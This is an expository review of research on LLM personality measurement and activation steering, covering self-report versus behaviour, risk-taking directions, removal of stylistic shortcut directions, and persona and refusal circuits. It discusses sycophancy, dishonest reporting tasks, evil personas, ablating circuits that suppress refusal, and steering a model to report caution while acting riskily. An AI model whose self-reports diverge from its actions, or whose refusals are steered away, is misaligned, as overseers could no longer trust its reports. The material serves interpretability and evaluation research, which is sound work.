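Broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too. Correlations between a Big Five trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20, whereas stated intentions correlate with the intended behaviour at about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore tested whether questions about intentions would work better for models. They used the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological framework whose questionnaires each cover one behaviour in one setting. For the card game, they asked the model how far it intended to follow a cautious strategy or a gain-seeking one.

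Eleven models answered such questions and did the matching task in the same conversation. The correlation between self-report and behaviour was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game, with an average of 0.40. The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. So at least some of the mismatch between self-report and behaviour in earlier work came from the choice of questions.

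On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotyped answers, the more of them it tended to give. The researchers had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The 0.40 average excludes this task, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. A consistently reversed self-report would mislead anyone who took it at face value, though it may still be useful to someone who knows about the reversal.

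Testing self-report and behaviour in the same conversation can also affect the result, because a model that has just described its intentions can read them while it does the task. The researchers found that asking a model to evaluate a strategy made it more likely to adopt that strategy. When they tested self-report and behaviour in separate conversations, the relation between the two held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. Persona prompts made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

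### Steering both with the same direction

In all these studies, the questionnaire and the task are different prompts, so they may put the model in quite different internal states. Researchers can get around this with steering, by adding the same vector to the model during both. Kocielnik and colleagues did this in a study of risk-taking published in October 2026.

They tested nine ways of extracting a direction for risk-taking, in four families. The families differ in what the researchers contrast.

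| Source of the direction | Methods | The risk-seeking side of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | A command to take risks in the game, or a stated intention to seek gains in it |
| The model's own choices | 2 | Game boards on which the model would turn over more cards than on others |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 3 | For example, someone who puts much of their income into a volatile stock |
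| Big Five profiles | 2 | Someone outgoing, curious and careless, with no mention of risk |

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. One of the two behavioural tasks was the Columbia Card Task. The other was the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which every pump of a balloon earns money but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. In both tasks, the model commits to a number in advance. The researchers did not have it write an answer. They read the probability that it assigned to each possible number of cards, $k$, and computed

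$$R = \log P(k > 16) - \log P(k \le 16)$$

which rises as the model becomes more likely to turn over more than half of the cards. They did the same for pumps.

One of the two questionnaires was the Big Five Inventory, whose 44 items never mention risk. The researchers combined its scales into a profile typical of human risk-takers, who score high on openness and extraversion and low on the other three traits. In the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents directly rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race. The researchers scored both questionnaires by comparing the probabilities of high and low ratings.

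To steer, they scaled each direction by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, and added it with both signs:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat v, \qquad S = R(+\alpha) - R(-\alpha)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction rescaled to length 1, $\alpha$ is the dose, and $S$, the swing, is the total change between steering towards caution and steering towards risk. The main experiment used $\alpha = 1$. The researchers repeated each measurement under 20 conditions that varied the layers, how the direction was constructed, and an unrelated role given to the model, such as a makeup artist.

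For comparison, they steered each model with eight control directions, which are random directions at the same dose. An effect counted only if

$$\frac{S - \bar S_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}} > 3.5$$

where $\bar S_{\text{control}}$ and $s_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the swings from the control directions. The comparison is with random directions rather than with zero, because averaging over 20 conditions would make even a change of a fraction of a card statistically significant.

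### What moved and what did not

The next table counts cells, where a cell is one extraction method tested on one model with one task or questionnaire. Median swings are in units of the standard deviation of the control swings. The table combines the two families that use trait descriptions.

| Source of the direction | Behavioural cells that cleared the control | Median behavioural swing | Self-report cells that cleared the control | Median self-report swing |
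|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk-taker), 0.4 (Big Five) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk-taker), 8.9 (Big Five) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Mostly none | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five Inventory), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

Directions from trait descriptions, which most resemble published trait directions, made the models describe themselves as risk-takers. They did not make the models take more risks than a random direction might.

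The trait directions' effect on behaviour was not necessarily zero, since the median swings were slightly positive and the confidence intervals exclude zero. The spreads that Kocielnik and colleagues report for the card game show roughly how large an effect the test could miss. One standard deviation of the control swings is about 0.07 in Qwen and 0.013 in Ministral, so the thresholds for counting an effect are about 0.24 and 0.05 respectively. A trait direction could have raised the odds of choosing more than half of the cards by up to 28 per cent in Qwen, or 5 per cent in Ministral, without being counted. The behavioural effects of these directions were therefore small as well as hard to distinguish from noise.

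Directions built from the model's own choices beat the control by a wide margin in every behavioural cell, but they don't appear to capture the general disposition that trait descriptions had missed. A general willingness to take risks should show up in both tasks, yet these directions kept only 7 per cent of their effect on the other task. For example, one direction built from the balloon task changed the log-odds of a risky choice by 1.63 in that task, which multiplies the odds by about five, but by only 0.03 in the card game.

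A possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that these directions capture how good a particular board looks. A model presumably turns over more cards when fewer of them carry a penalty, so the boards on the two sides of the contrast differ in their odds and payoffs. Steering may then make every board look favourable, which would lead even a cautious player to turn over more cards. Information about cards would not help a model decide when to stop pumping a balloon.

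Only task instructions changed both self-report and behaviour, but most of their effect on behaviour came from the surface cues described earlier. None of the four families therefore produced a direction that reliably changed both for reasons other than its wording. The researchers could also combine directions so that a model reported more caution while making riskier choices, so a model that reports caution on a questionnaire may still not act cautiously.

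### Was the steering too weak?

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a larger dose would make the trait appear in behaviour. They raised the dose in steps from 0.5 to 8 for seven of the nine methods, including two from each of the trait-description families. For these families, the average behavioural swing stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control standard deviations at every dose.

Some individual cells exceeded the control at higher doses. Below dose 3, the only ones to do so moved in the wrong direction, with Qwen becoming more cautious in the card game. From dose 3 upwards, several moved towards risk, nearly all in the balloon task. The researchers regard these as side effects in particular models and tasks, because the average for each family hardly changed.

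They also gave the models the same texts as system prompts, without steering. At a dose of 1, prompts had a median effect 11 times as large as steering, so they show what the descriptions can do at full strength. The researchers measured the balance between the two outcomes as the behavioural share,

$$\frac{b}{|b| + |s|}$$

where $b$ and $s$ are the changes in behaviour and self-report. The share is 0.5 if both change equally. For task instructions given as prompts, its median was 0.51, and for trait descriptions it was 0.15. The models thus treated a description of a thrill-seeker mainly as a guide to how to describe themselves, even when it was plainly in view.

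Still, the prompts changed behaviour 15% as much as they changed self-report, and none moved behaviour the wrong way. With steering, the median share for the same descriptions was only 4%. Reducing a description to a single direction may lose some of its link to the model's choices. These results give some support to the view that models connect traits with behaviour, but not to the claim that these trait directions capture the connection.

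### How far the result reaches

The study's version of the persona-vector method differs from the standard procedure in ways that probably weakened it. It used five fixed prompt templates and twelve questions, with one response to each combination and no filtering by a judge. The questions came from work on the Big Five, and three of them concern planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. A model playing a risk-seeker answered these by sounding spontaneous and disorganised, so the contrast was partly about conscientiousness. The researchers also left this method out of the experiment with higher doses. It accounts for only 8 of the 40 behavioural cells, and its failure there is weak evidence about how a direction from the full procedure, with questions about risk, would perform.

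The families also differed in where researchers read the activations. For task instructions and the model's own choices, they read them just before the model chose. For most trait descriptions, they read them while the model processed neutral text. A vector taken just before a decision might affect decisions more strongly, whatever it represents. The results with prompts partly address this concern, because prompts involve no extraction and the order of the methods was similar. But this check can't cover the directions from the model's own choices, which have no text to put in a prompt.

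Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, while behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. Psychologists may conclude from such results that one round of a card game is a poor measure of a person's disposition towards risk, but they don't usually conclude that nobody has one. If they are right, failing to change the number of cards is weaker evidence against a trait direction than it seems, and the 7 per cent transfer between the two games is less surprising.

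That defence makes trait directions less useful. If two games about pursuing reward under risk have little in common, "risk-seeking" is too broad a term for predicting what a model will do in either. It would also be odd to accept a questionnaire as evidence that a direction captures risk-taking but reject every task in which the model could take a risk.

The results from the balloon task and DOSPERT are less reliable than the others. In the balloon task, the models assigned only about 4 per cent of their probability to valid answers because they seldom reply with a bare number, so the scores reflect a small part of what the models would have written. Scaling by the control directions made DOSPERT scores less comparable between models, though it made the other measures more comparable, so the median of 33.4 for task instructions on DOSPERT is a rough figure. Neither problem affects the card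 game or the Big Five Inventory, which showed the same pattern.

The study also covers only one trait, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that made single decisions without reasoning first. A larger model that plans over many steps might connect its self-description to its actions more closely. The result for risk also may not hold for altruism or honesty.

### Other instruments and evidence of wider effects

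Whether steering appears to work depends a good deal on the questionnaire. Directions from task instructions moved scores on DOSPERT, which asks about risk, about five times as far as scores on the Big Five Inventory. Most of this came from the direction built on statements of intention, such as intending to follow a gain-seeking strategy. Questions about specific intentions also predicted unsteered behaviour much better than the Big Five did. These results fit the finding in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* that Big Five directions steered well in some contexts and poorly in others.

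A model that answers Yes to "I enjoy parties" is describing itself, so the question tests self-report rather than behaviour, even in a multiple-choice format. Many of the persona datasets that Tan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues used have this form. Steering results on them therefore belong with self-report, even though no judge is involved and tone does not affect the score.

The clearest evidence that a trait direction can change choices still comes from Sun and Zhang's games, in which steering towards altruism made the model give away more money. With their forgiveness direction, what the model said and what it chose differed in the same way as in the risk study.

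Several differences could explain why the altruism direction affected behaviour when the risk direction did not. The altruism direction was made with a method closer to the full recipe, including a judge's filter and questions about the trait. Giving money away is also almost the definition of altruism, whereas the number of cards a risk-taker should turn over depends on the odds. Finally, the model in the altruism test wrote about its situation as well as naming a sum. If a steered model writes generous sentences first, they may lead it to name a generous sum. In the card game, Kocielnik and colleagues read the choice before the model had written anything, so its writing style could not influence the decision in this way.

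Advice lies between wording and choice. Steering led Lu and colleagues' extremist environmentalist persona to recommend milder tactics, which changed the content of the advice as well as its tone. Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios would allow a more systematic test, because their judge records only which of two actions the model recommends. Nobody appears to have combined those scenarios with trait directions, but that would be a natural next experiment.

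Training can also bring a model's self-reports closer to its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues mention work by Betley and others in which models fine-tuned on risky choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking. In that case behaviour influenced self-description, while a trait direction built from descriptions depends on influence in the opposite direction. The work still shows that the gap between self-report and behaviour can change, and that a result for one version of a model may not hold after further training.

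### A protocol for testing a direction

These studies suggest a test that most groups with access to a model's activations could run. It uses one direction at one steering strength, a questionnaire, at least two choice tasks and a set of controls.

Researchers should fix the direction, the layers and the dose before they look at any of the model's choices, then use the same settings throughout. If they tune the dose separately for each task, they may find one at which almost any direction seems to work. A sensible dose is the strongest one that leaves ordinary answers coherent. They can test other doses afterwards to see whether a null result depends on the one they chose.

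The questionnaire should be in a separate conversation, so that the model can't read its answers while it does the tasks. It should include reversed items, for which disagreement indicates the trait. Otherwise, a direction that merely makes the model agree with everything would be mistaken for a trait direction. A few questions about what the model intends to do in the specific tasks would help show whether a mismatch between its answers and its behavior comes from the model or from questions that are too broad.

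The choice tasks should differ in structure and should not name the trait, because a word such as "risk" might activate the same vocabulary that the researchers used to build the direction. The table gives some examples. The card game and the Dictator Game come from the studies above, and the rest are suggestions or variations on familiar tests.

| Trait | First choice task | Second choice task |
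|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | How many cards to turn over | A certain payment or a gamble with the same average payoff |
| Altruism | How much of 100 dollars to give to a stranger | Whether to spend some of a limited budget of steps on another agent's job |
| Sycophancy | Whether to keep a correct answer after the user disputes it | Which of two essays is better, when the user says they wrote the worse one |
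| Dishonesty | What number to report from a private die roll, when higher numbers pay more | How many failed tests to list for a user who hopes there are none |

In at least one task, a stronger trait should lead to a smaller number or to an answer that isn't a number. In the risk study, more cards, more pumps and higher DOSPERT ratings all counted as more risk, and DOSPERT has no reversed items. A direction that only made large numbers more likely could therefore have raised all three. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the model choose between a certain payment and a gamble, as long as they vary which option comes first and which letter it has. Gao and colleagues found that steering can follow an option's letter instead of its meaning.

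The controls need to include random directions at the same layers and steering strength. Eight is a reasonable minimum, since Kocielnik and colleagues used that many and still needed a threshold of 3.5 standard deviations. It is just as important to include a direction for the trait's usual style, matched in the same way. If steering toward an enthusiastic tone makes the model turn over as many extra cards as the risk-taking direction does, a risk-taking disposition is not a good explanation for the extra cards.

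A null result also needs a positive control to show that the task can detect a change. In the risk study, directions derived from the model's own choices served as that control, since they strongly changed its behavior in both games. For other traits, a plain instruction in the prompt will often be enough. If telling the model to give generously doesn't change how much it gives, the task can't show whether an altruism direction works.

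Researchers should report results for each task separately, along with how much probability the model gives to valid answers. An average over tasks could look respectable even if the whole effect came from one task. To measure how well a direction built from one task works on a second, they can divide its effect on the second task by the effect of a direction built from that second task. Kocielnik and colleagues got 7 per cent this way.

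Finally, researchers could run each choice task twice, once with the model answering immediately and once with it writing out its reasons first. If the direction changes the choice only when the model writes its reasons first, it may be affecting the choice through the wording. To check, researchers could copy the steered model's reasons into an unsteered model's context and let it choose. If the unsteered model makes the same choice, the text was enough to produce it.

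## Removing the stylistic part and seeing what remains

Questionnaires and choice tasks show how steering with a trait direction changes a model's answers, but not which part of the direction causes the change. Researchers who suspect that a direction is partly stylistic can subtract the stylistic part, steer with the remainder and measure how much of the effect is left.

### How removal works

The method needs shortcut directions, which researchers build to capture surface features. A shortcut direction for harsh tone, for example, could be the difference between the mean activations for harsh and gentle replies that are equally harmful. Researchers need a separate version for every layer they steer, because directions change with depth. Kocielnik and colleagues found that most of their steering directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their own versions two layers away, and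 that the similarity was close to chance eight layers away.

The next step is to orthonormalise the shortcut directions. This means replacing them with unit vectors $\hat q_1, \dots, \hat q_k$ that are at right angles to one another and span the same space. Researchers then subtract the trait direction's component along each one:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v \cdot \hat q_i)\,\hat q_i$$

They steer with $v'$ under the same conditions as with $v$, and divide the new effect by the old one to get the retention:

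$$\text{retention} = \frac{S(v')}{S(v)}$$

Finally, they repeat the procedure with $k$ random directions, to check that the loss doesn't come simply from removing that many dimensions.

In the earlier three-axis example, the trait direction was $(1, 2, 1)$, where the axes are the trait, tone and reply length. Removing tone leaves $(1, 0, 1)$ and raises the cosine with the trait axis from 0.41 to 0.71. Removing length as well leaves $(1, 0, 0)$, which is the trait axis.

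The example also shows why orthonormalising matters. Suppose one shortcut direction is pure tone, $(0, 1, 0)$, and the other mixes tone and length equally, $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting each component separately gives $(1, -1.5, -0.5)$, because some of the tone is subtracted twice. Steering with this vector would make the replies gentler than normal. Orthonormalising the two directions first gives the correct $(1, 0, 0)$.

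Retention depends on what researchers measure. If a judge's score weights tone half as much as the trait, $(1, 2, 1)$ raises the score by $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ raises it by 1, so retention is 50 per cent. On a task where only the trait affects the score, retention is 100 per cent.

Rescaling the shortened vector would distort retention. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of projection to isolate the unique effect of each of several factors, including the weekday as a placebo, and then rescales every result to length 1 to make the factors comparable. In a retention test, however, if $(1, 0, 0)$ were stretched back to the original length of 2.45, it would raise the judge's score by 2.45. Retention would then appear to be 122 per cent, although half of the original effect came from tone.

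Removing a known topic direction can repair a badly skewed direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes a test on ten concepts in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one group of topics. The skew lowered a mean-based vector's steering score from 0.565 with balanced data to 0.306. The skewed vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, so topic made up as much as 72 per cent of its squared length. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. The paper's own method, which does not need topic labels, scored 0.543.

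A drop in the effect does not by itself show that the removed part was superficial. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), vectors built from a model's answers steered less well after researchers removed a component found at the boundary where the answer begins. The paper interprets this component as relevant to carrying out the behaviour, so it would not be a confound.

### Removing too much

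The three-axis example is convenient because its axes are at right angles. Suppose instead that the trait and tone axes have a cosine of 0.6. One can then write the trait axis as

$$\hat u_{\text{trait}} = 0.6\,\hat u_{\text{tone}} + 0.8\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is at right angles to tone. Removing tone leaves $0.8\,\hat w$, so even a perfect trait direction, containing nothing but the trait, loses a fifth of its length. What remains also points about 37 degrees away from the trait axis, and therefore pushes along that axis only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ times as far as before. A measure that responded only to the trait would show a loss of 36 per cent, which a researcher could easily mistake for the share due to style.

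*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) proves the general rule. If the removed part makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the original vector's squared length, then the ratio of the remaining vector's length to the original length and the cosine between the two vectors are both $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.36.

An overlap of 0.6 is realistic for character traits. In *PERSONA*, the directions for "outgoing" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.635, and those for "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.751. A calm manner is a stylistic correlate of dependability, but removing the "calm" direction from the "dependable" direction would leave only 66 per cent of its length. *PERSONA* attributes these overlaps to stereotypes in the training data rather than faults in the vectors. If that is right, the model's representation of dependability includes calmness, and projection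 can't separate the two without changing the concept.

Over-correction is worse if the shortcut direction contains some of the trait. Suppose the harsh replies used to build the tone direction were also more harmful than the gentle ones, so this direction is proportional to $(1, 2, 0)$. Removing it from $(1, 2, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, which contains only the reply-length confound and none of the trait. The contrast sets for shortcut directions therefore need as much care as those for traits. The four-group design described earlier would avoid this problem because it varies harm and harshness independently.

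### Twelve shortcut directions for risk-taking

Kocielnik and colleagues ran the most thorough removal experiment so far, as part of a study of risk-taking that compared directions from task instructions, the model's own choices and trait descriptions. They built twelve shortcut directions, none of which was meant to capture risk.

| Surface feature | Number of directions | Example of the contrast |
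|---|---|---|
| An instruction to produce a large quantity | 3 | Always turn over many cards, or few |
| A statement that mentions a large quantity | 1 | Having counted 47 books, or 2 |
| Vocabulary of the task | 1 | Turning over 12 cards, or opening 12 boxes |
| Bare numerals | 2 | 32 or 31, compared with 0 or 1 |
| Rating format | 1 | A request for a rating from 1 to 5, or ordinary prose |
| Agreement with questionnaire statements | 4 | Rating a statement 5, or 1 |

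Removing these directions is a useful test only if they affect the outcomes, so the researchers first steered with each one alone. The direction built from an instruction to turn over many cards moved the card-game score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the one built from a command to take risks. In the balloon task, the direction built from an instruction to make many pumps moved the score by 1.5, compared with 0.55 for the risk direction. The vocabulary direction, which keeps the number at 12 on both sides of its contrast, had no more effect than a random direction.

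The researchers then removed all twelve from each steering direction. Directions from task instructions kept 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour (95 per cent interval 18 to 47), while those from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent. The three families of directions that had changed questionnaire answers each kept 64 to 66 per cent of their effect on self-report.

Most of the loss for task instructions came from removing quantity. Removing only two quantity directions reduced retention to 43 per cent, and removing only the numerals reduced it to 58 per cent. Removing the rating format or the task vocabulary did not reduce retention.

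The 32 per cent figure depends on the averaging method, since Kocielnik and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise estimates. The median across methods is 17 per cent, and the ratio of the average effects is 14 per cent. In any case, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from random steering. At every dose from 0.5 to 8, it was between 1.1 and 2.2 control standard deviations, below the threshold of 3.5.

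A small change to the vector could have a large effect. For directions from task instructions, removing 5 per cent of the length reduced the effect on behaviour by 59 per cent. By the rule above, the vectors before and after the removal had a cosine of 0.95, so they would have seemed almost identical to anyone who compared only the vectors.

Removing random subspaces hardly affected the steering, but this is a weak comparison because twelve random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions hold on average only a third of a per cent of a vector's squared length. A stricter control, proposed here, would remove random directions chosen to overlap with the trait direction as much as the shortcut directions do. If the random parts have no effect of their own, removing them should reduce the steering effect by $\varepsilon$, the share of squared length removed. For a 5 per cent loss of length, $\varepsilon$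 is about 10 per cent, so the observed 59 per cent loss of effect is far more than the size of the cut would explain.

It is less clear whether quantity is a surface feature here. In the card game, players take risks by turning over many cards, so an instruction to do so is partly an instruction to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may express part of the intended policy. However, directions from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect after the same removal, so a direction can make the model turn over more cards without relying on these cues. The researchers also rightly argue that any shortcut they missed would inflate the retained effect, but removing part of the risk concept along with the quantity would reduce it. The 32 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of the effect comes from risk.

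The self-report results are more favourable to trait directions, since nearly two thirds of the effect remained after removing the stylistic part. The remaining effect probably isn't just a tendency to agree with risky statements. The shortcut direction built from agreement with DOSPERT items had a cosine of at most 0.036 with the direction built from descriptions of someone who takes risks in various areas of life. By comparison, two directions built from trait descriptions had cosines of 0.58 to 0.77 with each other. One exception is a Big Five direction whose source text resembles the Big Five Inventory as closely as the agreement control does. That resemblance may explain some of its effect.

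The researchers also removed whole families of steering directions instead of shortcuts. Removing one other self-report family left the directions from risk descriptions with 72 per cent of their self-report effect on average, but removing all the others left only 7 per cent. For Big Five profiles, the figures were 76 and 33 per cent. These families overlap because they describe related traits, so the losses show that removing many plausible "confounds" can gradually remove the trait itself, and are not evidence of style.

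### Editing the vector or editing the model

So far, removal has changed only the vector that researchers add. They can also apply the same subtraction to the model's hidden states, its running activations, at every layer and token:

$$h \leftarrow h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot \hat q_i)\,\hat q_i$$

Removing the tone or quantity directions from the vector shows whether the effect depends on the vector containing them. The model can still represent tone or quantity, and later layers may add them in response to the edited vector. Removing the directions from the hidden states prevents the model from using them at all, so it shows whether the effect depends on them at any point before the output.

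Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve shortcut directions from the steering vector and, separately, from the model's hidden states. Self-report steering kept 64 to 66 per cent of its effect when they edited the vector, but none when they edited the hidden states (median retention −0.11). Removing twelve random directions from the hidden states left median retention at 0.99, so the loss was specific to the shortcut directions.

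The self-report effect may not have been all surface style, because the shortcut directions that were removed include numerals, the rating format and agreement with statements. A model needs something like these to answer a questionnaire, and without them a trait direction may be unable to change a 2 to a 4, whatever the direction represents. Removing them also shifted the models' answers when no steering was applied, which suggests that the removal interfered with answering in general.

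The study also shows that an effect can depend on a subspace without lying in it. Removing the task-instruction directions from the hidden states reduced the self-report effect of the trait-description directions by 58 to 77 per cent. Yet the changes that the trait-description directions made to the residual stream overlapped with the removed subspace about as little as random changes would. Editing the vector is therefore a better test of what a trait direction contains than editing the hidden states. A loss after editing the hidden states is hard to interpret unless researchers also show that the model still answers normally and can still respond to other kinds of steering.

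### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

Projection requires researchers to name each shortcut in advance. A sparse autoencoder can avoid this. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a very large set. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one with 131,072 latents for Llama-3.1-8B.

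They pass the activations from both sides of a contrast set through the autoencoder and score each latent by how well it separates the two sides:

$$s_j = \frac{\lvert \bar a_j^{\,T} - \bar a_j^{\,N} \rvert}{\sigma_{j,T}^2 + \sigma_{j,N}^2}$$

Here $\bar a_j$ is the latent's average value on one side and $\sigma_j^2$ is its variance there. The method multiplies the highest-scoring latents by a factor between 10 and 100 and leaves the others unchanged. It then converts the result back into activations and takes the difference in means as usual.

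On Llama, this raised the success rate of difference-in-means steering from 18 to 24 per cent for sycophancy, from 12 to 18 per cent for short-sighted pursuit of reward, and from 20 to 36 per cent for political speech. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the rate rose only from 28 to 30 per cent. Each test used 50 prompts, so the gain was three more successes for sycophancy and one for corrigibility. The researchers also tried many combinations of settings, and say that the best ones must be found by experiment. The gains were consistent across concepts, but most are too small to be strong evidence individually.

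The method has a more basic problem as a way to separate character from style. It reduces features that vary at random and amplifies those that reliably distinguish the two groups, so if evil replies are always harsher than kind ones, harshness gets a high score. In the three-axis example, tone has the largest gap, so with equal variances the method would select it first. Multiplying tone by 10 turns $(1, 2, 1)$ into $(1, 20, 1)$ and lowers the cosine with the trait axis from 0.41 to 0.05. The denoised vector might well still steer better, particularly if an LLM judge scores the result.

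Sparse autoencoders could be more useful for removing style from a trait direction. Researchers could inspect the highest-scoring latents and remove those that respond to style. Someone would still have to recognise style in the latents, but sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody thought to list.

### Three attention heads and their name

Researchers can also ask which parts of the model produce a direction, instead of splitting the direction itself into parts. Izawa and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) did this for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist who expects to fail).

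In one study, researchers extracted each persona's direction from the residual stream and from the input and output of every attention and MLP sub-layer. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, then turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and stayed almost constant after that. Steering the output of that attention layer strongly raised the trait score, while steering the MLP outputs had little effect.

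An attention layer's output is the sum of the outputs of its heads. To find which heads mattered, Izawa and colleagues scored each one by

$$s_{\ell,i} = \left\langle f(o_{\ell,i})\,W^O_{\ell,i},\; f(\mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell)) \right\rangle$$

where $f$ takes the difference in means, $o_{\ell,i}$ is the output of head $i$, and $W^O_{\ell,i}$ converts it into the dimensions of the residual stream. The score is high if the head contributes strongly in the same direction as the layer as a whole. The same three heads in Qwen and the same three in Llama ranked at the top for every persona. Ranking the heads by cosine, which ignores the size of their output, gave the same result.

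Izawa and colleagues then told Qwen to adopt each persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, remained stable, and Qwen's ability to follow instructions dropped only when they reached layer 19. Zeroing random heads had no comparable effect on trait scores. They concluded that the high-scoring heads specialise in style and persona, separately from knowledge.

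Izawa and colleagues also steered through these heads alone. Among replies that stayed coherent, this controlled the trait best in 20 of 24 comparisons with other places to steer. But when they amplified the three harmful personas, steering the heads sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction following more than steering the residual stream did. One would expect heads that only change style to do less damage. They infer that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts" and arise from circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning.

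This is some evidence that "evil" involves more than tone, but other explanations are possible. A model that plays a malicious assistant may give wrong answers or ignore instructions as part of the role. For hallucination, a lower knowledge score is close to what the trait means.

The location of the heads is a finding, but "three heads for six personas" oversimplifies it. The ablation involved more than three heads because it extended to three layers. For hallucination in Qwen, the researchers steered through three different heads in layer 19 because that layer worked better. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, several layers contained such heads, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B the best layer depended on the trait.

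The name "Style Modulation Heads" is less well supported. Stable coherence and knowledge scores show that the model doesn't need these heads to write fluently or recall facts, but the same could be true of heads that control a disposition. A model with its malice removed would probably still write clearly and pass general knowledge tests. The judge's trait scores don't distinguish style from disposition either, because its rubrics, like the persona definitions, mix style and substance.

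The contrast prompts suggest another explanation. For all six personas, one set of prompts introduces a special kind of assistant, such as an evil or humorous one, and the other introduces a helpful assistant. Since attention draws on earlier tokens, these heads may carry whatever persona the system prompt describes, including its aims, to the tokens of the reply. That would explain why the same heads work for personas as different as "evil" and "humorous", and it would make "persona heads" a better name for them.

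A behavioural task could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could tell the model to be selfish, switch off the heads, and have it play the Dictator Game. If the heads carry only style, the model should still keep most of the money but sound less selfish.

### Circuits from vectors and circuits from instructions

Steering through a few heads may also work differently from how the model produces a trait without steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A circuit is a set of connections between attention layers, MLPs and the output that carries a particular effect. To test a circuit, they kept its normal activations and gave every other connection its values from a contrasting run. They counted the circuit as faithful if this recovered at least 85 per cent of the difference between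 the runs.

The refusal direction came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts at layer 15. A circuit of only 699 out of 260,956 earlier connections reproduced the model's position along this direction. In a separate test, disabling 3,000 high-ranking connections lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, while disabling random connections hardly changed them. Restoring one number per prompt token, the position along the refusal direction, brought the log-odds back to 4.1, recovering 94.2 per cent of the loss. The direction therefore captures nearly everything those connections contributed to refusal.

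For sycophancy, by contrast, the direction was averaged over responses, as in the standard method. Steering against it lowered the judged sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through a circuit of 2,998 later connections gave almost the same score, 39.4. By the usual criteria, this is a successful trait direction with a compact mechanism.

To see how much it explains without steering, the researchers ran the model on the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be. They then replaced only the component along the trait direction:

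$$h' = h^{+} + \hat v\,\hat v^{\top}(h^{-} - h^{+})$$

Here $h^{+}$ is the activation under the sycophantic instruction and $h^{-}$ is the matching activation under the other instruction. Replacing a component with a value that actually occurs in the model is less disruptive than deleting it, so this avoids some of the difficulties with editing hidden states.

The experiment measured how much more probable a stored sycophantic answer was than a stored normal one under the model. Replacing the component along the trait direction removed 29.73 per cent of the instruction's effect. Replacing everything at right angles to the direction removed 48.51 per cent, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.80 per cent. The direction therefore contributes to sycophancy, but more of the effect comes from outside it.

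The circuits differed too. When the researchers compared the two instructions without using the vector, they found 50 connections whose removal lowered judged sycophancy from 80.2 to 45.9, but which accounted for only 8.7 per cent of the difference along the trait direction. A circuit that kept sycophancy close to its normal level needed about 100,000 connections. This difference in size is very large, although the two counts are not directly comparable because the circuits cover different parts of the model.

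These results don't show whether the direction captures praise or agreement. The stored answers differ in wording and substance, so both could affect the outcome. The "natural" sycophancy also came from an instruction, and models that flatter users without being told to may do so in another way. Refusal may be an unusually easy case, since it is a single decision that is often clear from the first few words of a response. The study covers only one model and two traits, but it clearly shows a direction that controls a trait well while capturing less than half of what produces it.

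### What removal cannot settle

If a trait direction keeps most of its effect after researchers remove certain stylistic features, this shows only that most of the effect doesn't depend on those features. For example, a direction for malice may keep 80 per cent of its effect after researchers remove length and harshness because it also captures theatrical language, which nobody listed as a feature to remove.

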